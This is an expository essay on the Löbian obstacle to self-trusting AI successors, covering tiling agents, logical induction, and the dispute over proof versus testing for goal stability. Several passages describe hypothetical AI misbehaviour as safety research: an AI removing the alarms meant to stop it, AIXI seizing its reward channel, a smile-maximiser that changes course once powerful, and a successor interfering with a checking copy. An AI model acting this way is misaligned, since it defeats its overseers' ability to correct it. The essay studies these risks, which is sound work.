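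In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Michael Roy Ames (2004) doubted that the machine needed a proof at all, and asked whether the difficulty arose only because Yudkowsky was planning to build a Gödel machine. He argued that people accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on to the next question, and that designers could set an AI's permitted doubt as low as they liked. He added that a system in contact with the real world can escape from paradoxes by checking. His example was the Santa Claus paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If we suppose the sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. An AI that checked whether Santa Claus exists would discover that something had gone wrong.

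Ames is right about most decisions. But looking for Santa Claus only helps once someone has drawn the false conclusion, and an agent choosing a successor has to judge conclusions the successor has not drawn yet. It can gather evidence by testing the successor on examples, as AI developers do with new models, but these tests don't prove that the successor's later conclusions will be true.

Goertzel suggested an AI whose reasoning was "paraconsistent / inconsistent". Chance or the outside world could push such a system into states of mind that nobody could predict from its initial axioms, so it would not miss improvements just because they were unprovable. He admitted that this carried obvious risks. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should be paraconsistent for safety, meaning that a contradiction should not allow it to prove every statement. People seem to reason this way already, since nobody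 who concludes that 2 + 2 = 5 goes on to believe everything else. But he saw no situation where a sane AI should believe both a statement and its denial. An inconsistent system can prove more than a consistent one, but it has no tendency to prove things that are useful or true.

Paraconsistency alone wouldn't remove Yudkowsky's original problem either. The Santa Claus argument derives whatever conclusion one puts into its self-referential sentence, without first deriving a contradiction. The usual proof of Löb's theorem follows the same pattern, with "provable" in place of "true".

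### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □P for "T proves P". Then:

If T proves "□P → P", then T proves P.

The arrow means "if … then". For example, by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if T can prove Goldbach's conjecture. One might have expected T to prove the conditional anyway, as a sign that T is reliable.

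The theorem follows in a few steps from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves "□P → P". Add the axiom "P is false" to T and call the enlarged theory T*.
2. T* proves that T does not prove P, because if T did, P would be true.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
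4. By Gödel's result, T* must therefore be inconsistent.
5. This means that "P is false" contradicts T, so T proves P.

An agent that is given a proof of P in T can check every line and then use P, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. The difficulty arises when the agent needs a general guarantee that the conclusions of proofs nobody has found yet will be true. It needs such a guarantee to approve a successor, because a successor is useful largely for finding proofs that its predecessor didn't.

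### The Löbian obstacle line by line

Fallenstein and Soares, then researchers at MIRI, give the clearest derivation in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). They describe an agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. Because the agent doesn't fully trust this component, it follows a suggestion only if the component supplies a proof in T that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback.

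Suppose the component suggests building a successor with the same design, which also uses T. The agent would like to argue as follows.

1. The successor will either take its own fallback action or take some action b after finding a proof in T that b is at least as good.
2. If T proves that b is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then b really is at least as good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its fallback.
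4. The successor's fallback, including the cost of building the successor, is at least as good as the agent's own fallback.
5. So building the successor is at least as good as the agent's own fallback.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's source code, and line 4 is an ordinary fact about the world. Line 2 has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for those actions that T already proves are at least as good as the fallback. The agent doesn't know in advance what the successor will do, so it needs line 2 for every available action, which means T would have to prove that no available action is worse than the fallback.

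Suppose a robot at the edge of a cliff, with standing still as its fallback, is deciding whether to approve a successor. The successor will take an action only if it proves, in a formal theory T, that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The robot also reasons in T, so to trust the successor it must prove in T that any such proof has a true conclusion. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about walking over the edge only if T also proves that walking over the edge is at least as good as standing still. If T's axioms are true, it cannot prove that, so the robot cannot use this argument to approve a successor, even an exact copy of itself. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The robot could still approve a successor if it had worked out everything the successor would do, but then it would have little use for one.

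Adding line 2 to T as a new axiom makes things worse, because the robot would then approve anything its suggestion component proposed. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves every statement to which the axiom applies, including the one about the cliff.

Fallenstein and Soares apply the argument to the Gödel machine and find a further problem. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is. If it carries on, its later decisions will depend on proofs in its current theory, but it cannot prove that this theory is consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that the theory contains a contradiction and that its future self will, by luck, use the contradiction to "prove" that the best possible policy is worth adopting. So it cannot prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on.

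A commenter on *AI reflection problem* pointed out that there are exceptions. One is the switch to pure lever-pressing in Schmidhuber's example, which the machine can prove worthwhile if no later version could earn more. The same commenter wondered whether the machine would ever complete a rewrite in less simple cases, and thought Löb's theorem was only one of many things that might prevent it. So the rewrites that are easiest to prove worthwhile may be the ones after which the machine stops improving. An intelligence explosion needs successors that find and approve further improvements, and the obstacle applies to such successors.

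### A chain of weaker theories

Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about itself, so an agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a standard theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. Each new theory proves that the earlier ones are consistent, because a theory that proves only true statements cannot prove a contradiction.

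An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ contains the missing line 2 for T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ has no such assumption about any theory, so the chain stops after three generations. Yudkowsky had described the shortest version in the 2004 thread, in a passage that Fidika (2004) quotes in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. A prover with one added assumption could write a prover with none, which could approve no further rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares start from T₇ and get seven generations.

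Builders could start with a million assumptions and get a million generations. They could also combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one, but the chain would still end. An agent that used the combined theory could approve a successor with any finite number of assumptions, but it would have to pick a number, and each later generation would have one fewer.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a generation. If each one is a new AI system that takes a month to build, a hundred assumptions would last more than eight years, longer than any fast takeoff. But Fallenstein and Soares treat even deciding to do nothing as choosing an identical successor. An agent that made one such choice every second would use up a million assumptions in less than 12 days. Fallenstein and Soares call the method unsatisfactory, and each generation can also prove less than the one before. But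 the limit does little to constrain a forecast of takeoff, because a builder can add assumptions with almost no effort.

### Partial solutions and the procrastination paradox

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors without this countdown. Yudkowsky announced their draft paper in a LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves successors like itself, with the same goals, so the design can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor.

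One technique in the paper, parametric polymorphism, replaces the numbered theories with a single theory that contains an unspecified number κ. If an agent's successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1, provided that κ is greater than zero. κ has no definite value in the theory, so there is no last generation, and every generation can use the same theory. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, another LessWrong post, confirms that such an agent can always tile. But the agent's trust is weaker than one would like. It cannot adopt its successor's conclusions unchanged, and it can never prove that κ is greater than zero, because that would prove its own consistency.

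Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper left much unsolved. It deals mainly with deterministic environments, and its extension to probabilities is, in the abstract's words, "very crude". It also lacks a good decision rule for agents with limited computing power, which cannot find the best possible action. A rule that accepts any action that is good enough is too lax.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky had described in 2013. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way,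 so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot reason like this, because it cannot assume that whatever its next self proves is true, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects the agent from the paradox, and that any solution must avoid bringing the paradox back.

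The paradox depends on an unlimited future. If the agent had to press the button within 100 steps, it could put the task off 99 times, but at the last step it could no longer rely on a later self to do it. A Gödel machine with a fixed lifetime also has a last step. A designer can often avoid the paradox by giving the goal a deadline.

A 2013 result by Fallenstein allows an unlimited series of successors without this kind of procrastination. It gives an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory Tₙ can trust the next one, Tₙ₊₁. An agent never runs out of theories because the numbers go up instead of down. However, the trust covers only statements that some checkable condition holds for every number. These include "At every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world", if a computer could in principle work out what happens up to any given step, but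 not "The button gets pressed at some time".

Fallenstein and Soares showed how to put a comparison of rewards into the permitted form. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the first reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later weight is half the previous one. After ten steps, all the remaining rewards together are worth at most 1/1,024. To show that plan A is at least as good as plan B, the agent cuts off both plans at some point and shows that A's reward so far, plus the most that could still follow, is at least B's reward so far. A computer can check this for any pair of cut-off points, and if it holds for every pair, A is at least as good. The method works only for agents that give later rewards less weight in this way.

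### From proofs to probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried replacing proof with probability. Yudkowsky presented this in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* as a fundamentally new approach to the obstacle. The system assigns a probability to every mathematical statement, including statements about its own probabilities. If it assigns a statement a probability strictly between two numbers a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that the statement's probability lies in that range.

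A variation on the liar paradox shows why the system can know its own probabilities only approximately. Let L be the sentence "the system gives L a probability below 1/2". If the probability of L were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this, so L would have probability 1. If it were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that, so L would have probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. The system can be certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range around 1/2, but cannot be certain of the exact value.

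This gives a system nearly complete knowledge of itself without a contradiction. But the proof shows only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, and doesn't provide a program to calculate it. Fallenstein also found that the system faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, provides a program for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a betting market in which traders buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. Before anyone has calculated the digit, a ticket for "the trillionth digit of π is 7" should cost about 10 cents. The program sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It therefore learns to trust its own later prices. Conditional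 on its price for a statement being above 90 cents next year, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% today.

Logical induction does not provide certainty, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so its prices may be badly wrong for any given length of time. The program is also far too slow for practical use. It is a method for forming beliefs, but a tiling agent has to make decisions too. LessWrong's topic page *Tiling agents* lists a June 2018 post called *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

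More recent work on tiling pays more attention to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents. Löb's theorem starts from a proof that whatever T proves is true, and an agent that is 99% confident of this doesn't have such a proof. It can still build the successor if the expected benefit outweighs the 1% risk.

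Armstrong's observation removes the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the successor will keep the agent's goals or its way of making decisions. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do preserve such properties. They study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it made any observations. Their results, which they call basic, are also about idealised agents.

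Some people who study current AI systems still read the older work. A June 2026 LessWrong post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, links to Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement. In continual learning, a model keeps learning while people use it, so real systems also raise the question of whether later versions will keep the properties of earlier ones.

### Does the obstacle slow a takeoff?

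Because AI developers rely on tests rather than proofs, Löb's theorem does not limit how often they can replace one model with another. It would slow a takeoff only if the systems involved had to prove that their successors' reasoning was sound.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they argue that the problem of trusting a successor still matters, for two reasons. First, source code is well suited to formal proof, and they expect a self-improving AI to use some form of logic whenever it needs to be very sure of something about a later version's code. Second, they expect similar difficulties in systems that don't rely on proofs. They point out that the procrastination paradox reappeared in Christiano's probabilistic system, and that the informal version of the paradox requires only an agent with enough trust in its successor's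 reasoning.

The second of these reasons has become weaker since 2014, at least for the obstacle itself. A probabilistic agent can avoid the obstacle. It may still procrastinate, but a deadline or a preference for earlier rewards can deal with that. The point about source code is stronger. Engineers already use formal proofs for some critical software, and an AI might do the same for a small and important part of its successor. But the obstacle arises only if the AI tries to prove that the successor's whole system of reasoning is sound, which it doesn't have to do to prove, for example, that a memory routine never overwrites the wrong data.

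Yudkowsky defended the research by comparing it to computer chess. A computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by examining every possible game. Nobody could build that computer, but he argued that someone who couldn't describe it would be too confused about chess to write a good program for a real one. Likewise, he thought someone who cannot say how an ideal agent would approve its successors must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted he could not be certain the two cases were alike. Engineers sometimes build a machine before anyone understands the ideal version; steam engines had been in use for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 how efficient a perfect heat engine could be.

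His comparison is also about building a *stable* AI, one whose goals survive its rewrites. A reply in the discussion of the 2013 post distinguished this from simply building an AGI: "Nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI."

Another participant in that discussion doubted that the model was relevant even to safety, arguing that one could equally well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its scoring rules according to which ones win games. If there were 10¹⁰ equally likely models, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. The reply was that a definite model, even a wrong one, lets researchers state exactly what is missing. For instance, a proof stays valid when new facts come in, but a probability can go down, so a method that relies on proofs doesn't carry over directly to probabilistic agents. This is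 a fair defence of doing the research, but it gives no reason to expect that real AI systems will run into the obstacle. The figure of 10¹⁰ was only an illustration, so it isn't evidence that they won't.

A commenter on *Strange loops*, a LessWrong post about self-reference, objected more directly that real agents cannot model the world perfectly anyway. They rely on rough descriptions that work in most situations, presumably including rough descriptions of themselves. People manage with quite poor models of their own minds. On this view, a real agent loses very little by lacking perfect self-knowledge.

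Limited computing power alone does not free real agents from this obstacle. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. He applied it to two programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If their searches are long enough, both find a proof and cooperate. Since a form of the theorem holds even when proof length is limited, an agent has to give up something else to avoid the obstacle, such as the demand for proof.

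An agent could avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by keeping part of itself fixed. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* proposed a machine with a fixed program M and a replaceable program O. O acts in the world, while M searches for programs it can prove would do better and replaces O with them. M never has to approve a successor to itself, so it can find many easy improvements to O without the theorem getting in the way. The commenter argued that this would preserve most of the speed-up from self-improvement, since any time M would have spent improving itself could go into making O self-modifying instead.

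This design works as long as O doesn't use proofs in M's theory to choose its own rewrites. If it does, M has to show that those proofs are trustworthy, and the obstacle returns. M could avoid this by giving O a weaker theory or letting it test its rewrites. O might also damage the hardware M runs on, and the commenter agreed that nobody knew how a machine should reason about that.

Paul Fidika drew the opposite conclusion about takeoff in the 2004 thread. He argued, partly from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, that an AI cannot always tell on its own which changes to itself will be useful, so it has to try them out in its environment. He thought the wait for feedback would make a hard takeoff impossible, but that depends on how long each test takes. If each test takes a day, an AI could go through 90 rounds in three months. With the 10% gain per round used earlier to illustrate Chalmers'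 argument, that would multiply its ability by more than 5,000. If each test takes a year, a hard takeoff would be impossible by this route. Neither Löb's theorem nor Fidika's argument shows how long a test would take.

A capable AI might still slow itself down to protect its goals. If it cares about what happens after it hands over control, it has a reason not to build a successor until it is confident that the successor will care about the same things. This could delay a takeoff considerably if that confidence is hard to get. The difficulty would come mostly from how complicated the successor is and how little the AI understands it, so it would remain even if someone solved the Löbian obstacle.

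## Whether a fast takeoff makes proofs necessary

The Singularity Institute expected a fast takeoff for reasons that did not depend on theorems, and this expectation was why it wanted theorems. If an AI might rewrite itself many times before anyone could step in, its designers would have to be confident in advance that its goals would survive. The institute's researchers thought that confidence would require something like a mathematical proof.

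Goertzel had once held the title of Director of Research at the institute, and he was still an advisor when he attacked this idea in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard and read. One of his premises was that a hard takeoff would probably end badly unless it started from a provably safe design, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Yudkowsky gave reasons for this premise in 2013. With those reasons added, the argument is:

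1. Soon after an AI reaches roughly human level, it will probably improve itself far beyond that level, too fast for people to correct its mistakes.
2. An AI that powerful would be disastrous for people unless its goals closely matched human values.
3. On the way, the AI will change its own code a huge number of times, and one bad change could corrupt its goals permanently.
4. Testing leaves a new risk of corruption at every change, but proof does not.

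The conclusion is that designers need something like proof before the AI starts to improve itself.

Goertzel doubted that human values are as fragile as the argument requires. He thought they were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But people whose values shift still hold most of their old values and can object to a change they dislike, while an AI with a slightly wrong copy of human values might have no such check. Theorems about self-improvement can't settle this disagreement, and even if the institute is right about fragility, showing that proof is necessary still requires the other premises.

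### How small risks add up

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained that the purpose of a proof was to stop the risk of catastrophe from recurring independently at each self-modification. He did not claim that a proof would make an AI perfectly safe.

Suppose every change to an AI's code has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, however well the earlier changes went. The chance that the goals survive n changes is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99% for ten changes, 90% for a hundred, 37% for a thousand, and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand.

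A proof based on a false axiom may be worthless, but this risk doesn't grow with each change the AI makes, because the axiom is either true or false from the start. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms are wrong and nothing else can fail, the goals have a 95% chance of surviving, whether the AI makes one change or a billion. This works only if every successor can rely on the same axioms, which is why the Löbian obstacle mattered so much to MIRI.

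Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala had argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that the institute should not rely on a provably safe design alone. Yudkowsky replied to Fox that over a billion changes, "any conditionally independent probability will sum to ~1". This is too strong, since a risk of one in a trillion per change would add up to only 0.1%. But ordinary testing could hardly show that a risk was so small. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion. To be 95% confident of this from tests alone, the designers would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

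The result for a thousand changes depends heavily on assuming that the risks are independent and that nobody repairs the damage. In each row below, the first change has a 0.1% chance of going wrong.

| Assumption | Chance that the goals survive 1,000 changes |
|---|---|
| Each change has its own separate risk | 37% |
| Half the risk comes from one flaw shared by all the changes, and half is separate | 61% |
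| All the risk comes from one shared flaw | 99.9% |
| The risks are separate, but someone catches and undoes 99% of the errors | 99% |
| The risks are separate, but each is 10% smaller than the one before | 99% |

A shared flaw might be a mistake in the test suite that the AI uses for every change. If the suite is sound, all the changes are safe, and if it isn't, they may all be unsafe. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between, because a test suite has many blind spots and a given change may run into only one of them. The risk could shrink over time if the AI gets better at checking its own work, or grow if each version is harder to understand than the last.

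The number of changes matters just as much. In the earlier example based on Chalmers' argument, an AI that gains 10% per generation becomes a hundred times more capable in 49 generations. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of losing the AI's goals, they have a 95% chance of surviving all 49. Yudkowsky's billion changes would include very small edits, many of which could not affect the AI's goals. He accepted that some parts of an AI need less rigour. In an October 2013 conversation (transcript in MIRI 2014), he was willing to put a well-understood statistical vision system into a safe AI without a proof, as long as it only formed beliefs and did not make decisions. He was worried about the parts that control how the AI changes itself.

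None of these calculations includes time. If each change carries an independent 0.1% risk, a thousand changes carry the same total risk whether they take a century or an afternoon. A fast takeoff strengthens the case for proof only because it leaves people less time to find and undo errors.

### Whether anyone could catch the errors

Yudkowsky thought that errors in an AI's goals would be much harder to catch than errors in its beliefs. In the conversation MIRI published, he said that with beliefs "reality bites back". An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which its healthy parts can notice. But if a faulty change alters 10% of its utility function, nothing in the other 90% marks the new part as a mistake. An AI that wants to make paperclips doesn't discover from experience that it should want something else.

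Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student working on AI, suggested that the AI could learn its values instead of having them written in. Its designers would give it a rule for working out what to value, and a mistake in what it learned might then be as easy to correct as any other false belief. Yudkowsky replied that getting this rule right would be about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would be making sure the rest of the AI kept following it through self-improvement.

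Yudkowsky is right that an AI has no built-in reason to reject its new goals, but the correction could come from elsewhere. Developers can compare a new version with the old one. An unchanged copy of the old version can do the same at machine speed, even if people could not keep up. The copy, though, might be too weak to understand its successor, and it would help only if the successor could not interfere with it.

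Yudkowsky's other objection to testing was that an AI's circumstances change once it becomes much more capable, so even accurate tests of a weaker AI may not predict what it will do later. He imagined an AI whose real goal was to produce smiles. It had made people happy in its last 10,000 trials because that was the only way it could get smiles. Once it could produce them directly, it would cover everything in smiley faces.

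Steinhardt answered that an AI has to cope with changing circumstances long before it becomes superintelligent, so a design this brittle would fail before then. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also found it strange that an AI with such a detailed understanding of people would have such a crude goal. He thought many potentially dangerous AIs might make a disabling mistake first. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe.

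The smile example is a good reason to distrust tests but a weak argument for proving that goals survive self-modification, because the AI in the example never changes its goal. A proof that every successor would keep the same goal would only guarantee that they all wanted smiles.

A commenter on Fox and Sotala's essay proposed several imperfect layers of security, such as a proof, limits in the utility function and an alarm for suspicious behaviour. If three layers each miss one failure in ten and their errors are independent, one failure in a thousand gets past all three. Another commenter replied that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeated every layer, so one failure in ten would still get through. Independence therefore helps when several safeguards check the same change, even though independent risks are a disadvantage over a long series of changes.

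Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback but thought that an AI that can rewrite itself will remove them unless its own goals give it a reason to keep them. The AI would have to consider it better to let people suspend and examine it than to carry on, and he considered designing such a goal a hard open problem. He also thought researchers should abandon an approach that sets off an alarm, but he expected careless ones to fix the visible fault and declare the AI safe again.

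### Whether takeoff would leave no time

As an alternative to proof, Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and assistants for scientists, and studying their behaviour. People could then develop a theory of AGI ethics from experiments and decide whether to go further. In his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he acknowledged that this plan makes no sense to someone who thinks one of these early systems might suddenly take off. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He didn't know how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff after that.

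In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend donations to the institute, partly because he believed its safety theory would matter only if AI made a "discrete jump" to general intelligence. He thought such a jump unlikely. He argued that more specialised AI might first change the world so much, or help so much with safety research, that any earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet or even the computer existed.

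Karnofsky also questioned whether a powerful AI would have to act for itself. Google Maps scores routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He suggested that an AGI could likewise be a "tool" that only displays its recommendations, and people could use it to work out how to build anything more dangerous. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* dealt only with this objection. Another reply, in the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that calling an AI a tool would not make it much easier to design safely, because "safe math is rare and hard".

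A systems administrator there gave a more practical reason to expect agents. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. AI developers have since moved the same way, from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. However, the administrator would have wanted to improve the program himself, one change at a time, rather than let it improve itself. An AI can therefore be an agent without making a huge number of unsupervised changes to its own code.

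Fox and Sotala accepted that if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, the institute should work on a provable design, however unlikely it was to succeed. But they did not think anyone knew that a hard takeoff would follow. In a soft takeoff, people could control the early systems for a while and perhaps use them to solve the remaining safety problems. They also expected that teams using imperfect methods would build AGI before a team that insisted on proof, so the institute might finish a perfect design too late for anyone to use it.

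So far, AI has advanced through a long series of systems that people could use and study, as Goertzel and Karnofsky expected. This has provided experience that the institute did not expect to have. Progress so far doesn't show that the later stages will be as gradual, a question that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length.

### What could still go wrong with a proof

Even if proof removes the risk that recurs at each change, the remaining risk might be large. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AGI with a formal argument for its safety, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because switching on the AGI would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without testing it first.

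Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Dai pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. This still happened after decades of practice, and Dai expected proofs about AGI to be much harder. Karnofsky added that the AI's model of the world could be wrong in a way that became apparent only after the AI had changed its surroundings.

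A cryptography researcher who commented on Fox and Sotala's essay had seen a peer-reviewed theorem turn out to be false. Someone found a counterexample after a student tried to implement the theorem for his thesis. The researcher told the story in support of Yudkowsky, to show that professionals who work with proofs don't expect perfect safety from them. But it also supports Karnofsky's point about testing, because the attempt to use the theorem exposed the mistake.

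Goertzel had raised further difficulties in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. A proof about a physical computer depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise. It also needs an exact definition of the goal, and he thought that human values were too vague and changeable to write down as a formula. He had sketched a design of his own, called GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. He suspected that any AI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. (Shane Legg, another AI researcher, argued that such proofs were impossible in principle.)

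With Karnofsky's estimate in the earlier calculation, the choice between proof and testing depends heavily on the number of changes. If proof leaves a 90% chance of disaster, the AI's goals have a 10% chance of surviving. With testing and an independent 0.1% risk per change, the chance stays above 10% for the first 2,300 changes or so, after which proof would be better. Karnofsky's figure was a personal judgement, and he admitted he had no tight argument for it. Still, someone who expects a few hundred important changes could reasonably prefer testing, while someone who expects a billion could not, unless nearly all the errors could be corrected.

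Fox and Sotala said, as a rough comparison, that they would rather have a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety than a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety. Multiplied out, that is 16% against 10%. Yudkowsky replied that people often brought him ideas they thought had a 40% chance of working, and that the real chance was zero. He thought they would discover this only if they tried to find a solution they could know was right. This is plausible advice for researchers, but he gave no analysis in his reply that would let a reader check whether the chance was zero.

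### The dispute over ordinary verification

Steinhardt also doubted that Löb's theorem would trouble a real AI that used proofs. Engineers already verify many programs, although the halting problem shows that no method can settle every case. In a LessWrong discussion, he argued that a self-modifying AI could likewise verify its modifications, because it can choose ones that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of its world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that a new program might make. A computer could then check whether the program could ever reach a forbidden group. The AI would miss some safe improvements because it couldn't prove them safe, but he didn't consider this a serious handicap.

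A researcher who worked on the Löbian obstacle replied that this method checks only the next program. A self-improving AI might start a series of a million successors, each building the next, and the first AI could not check the details of a final design that only the second-to-last AI would understand. It would need a general reason to trust the whole series, so it would face the Löbian obstacle again.

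Before Steinhardt made his proposal, the researcher had asked what would happen if Steinhardt became a computer emulation and tried to make billions of changes to himself while keeping his values. The researcher expected Steinhardt either to fail or to stop, because careful human reasoning would not make him confident enough about each change. Formal proof was the only way the researcher knew to reach that confidence.

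Steinhardt said that MIRI's argument was very abstract, and that his concrete experience with AI and program verification suggested the opposite. His proposal works if people or AI systems can stop after each generation and check the next one, while the researcher's reply holds if the first AI has to vouch for a very long series of generations in advance. Löb's theorem doesn't show which of these situations a real AI would be in.

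### Blueprints, confusion and warnings

A theorem about an ideal agent might be useful even if proof isn't necessary, but how useful depends on what researchers want from it. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser comes close to treating ideal agents as blueprints. He says he would program an AI to use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses. Goertzel objects that the arguments for such ideals don't apply to minds with limited computing power. One standard argument for probability theory, for example, assumes that a mind will reach the same estimate by every possible route, which in practice only a mind with unlimited computing power could do. Muehlhauser replies that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science works better than tradition because it approximates it more closely.

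An approximation is less suitable for Yudkowsky's purpose than for prediction, where a slightly inaccurate weather forecast is still useful. If an ideal proof checker never accepts a bad change but its approximation accepts one in a thousand, the 0.1% risk per change returns. Fox and Sotala made a similar point about whole AI systems. Researchers had scaled AIXI down into a few toy programs, and Fox and Sotala expected any real AGI based on the institute's theory to differ just as much from the original mathematics. It would then need the same practical safeguards as any other AGI.

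Yudkowsky said that his work on tiling agents was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it mainly as a way to remove confusion, comparing it to a computer that plays perfect chess given unlimited time. His 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* develops this idea by imagining people who want to send a rocket to the Moon but haven't discovered Newton's mechanics. One group of researchers studies how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth. Critics complain that real rockets face wind and fuel problems, and that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. The researchers answer that people who don't understand the cannonball have no idea where to point the rocket.

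The comparison is persuasive because readers know that Newton's laws work for both cannonballs and rockets. It is less clear whether intelligence has similar laws, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*. He contrasted momentum in physics, which a short formula gives exactly, with fitness in evolutionary biology. Fitness is also a useful concept, but it depends on so many details of an animal's body and surroundings that no short formula can predict which animals will thrive. If intelligence is more like fitness, we may learn little about the AI systems people build from a theory of ideal agents, even if the theory is correct.

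Theorems can also serve as warnings. Yudkowsky argued in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that AIXI had been valuable because it let critics state exactly what was wrong with it. For example, AIXI might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. It also doesn't treat itself as part of the physical world, so it may not understand that dropping an anvil on its computer would destroy it. He hoped critics would find equally definite faults in the tiling design, and said that a list of five important properties it lacked would be significant progress.

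A warning about an ideal system applies to a real one if both share the feature that causes the trouble. The reward problem could affect any AI that tries to maximise a signal it can tamper with. The Löbian obstacle affects far fewer systems, because it arises only in those that require proof. Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem would bring anyone closer to a safe AI. He thought researchers had to start somewhere and would learn more from a problem with definite right and wrong answers than from a purely verbal debate.

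### The review of MIRI's research and its later change of plan

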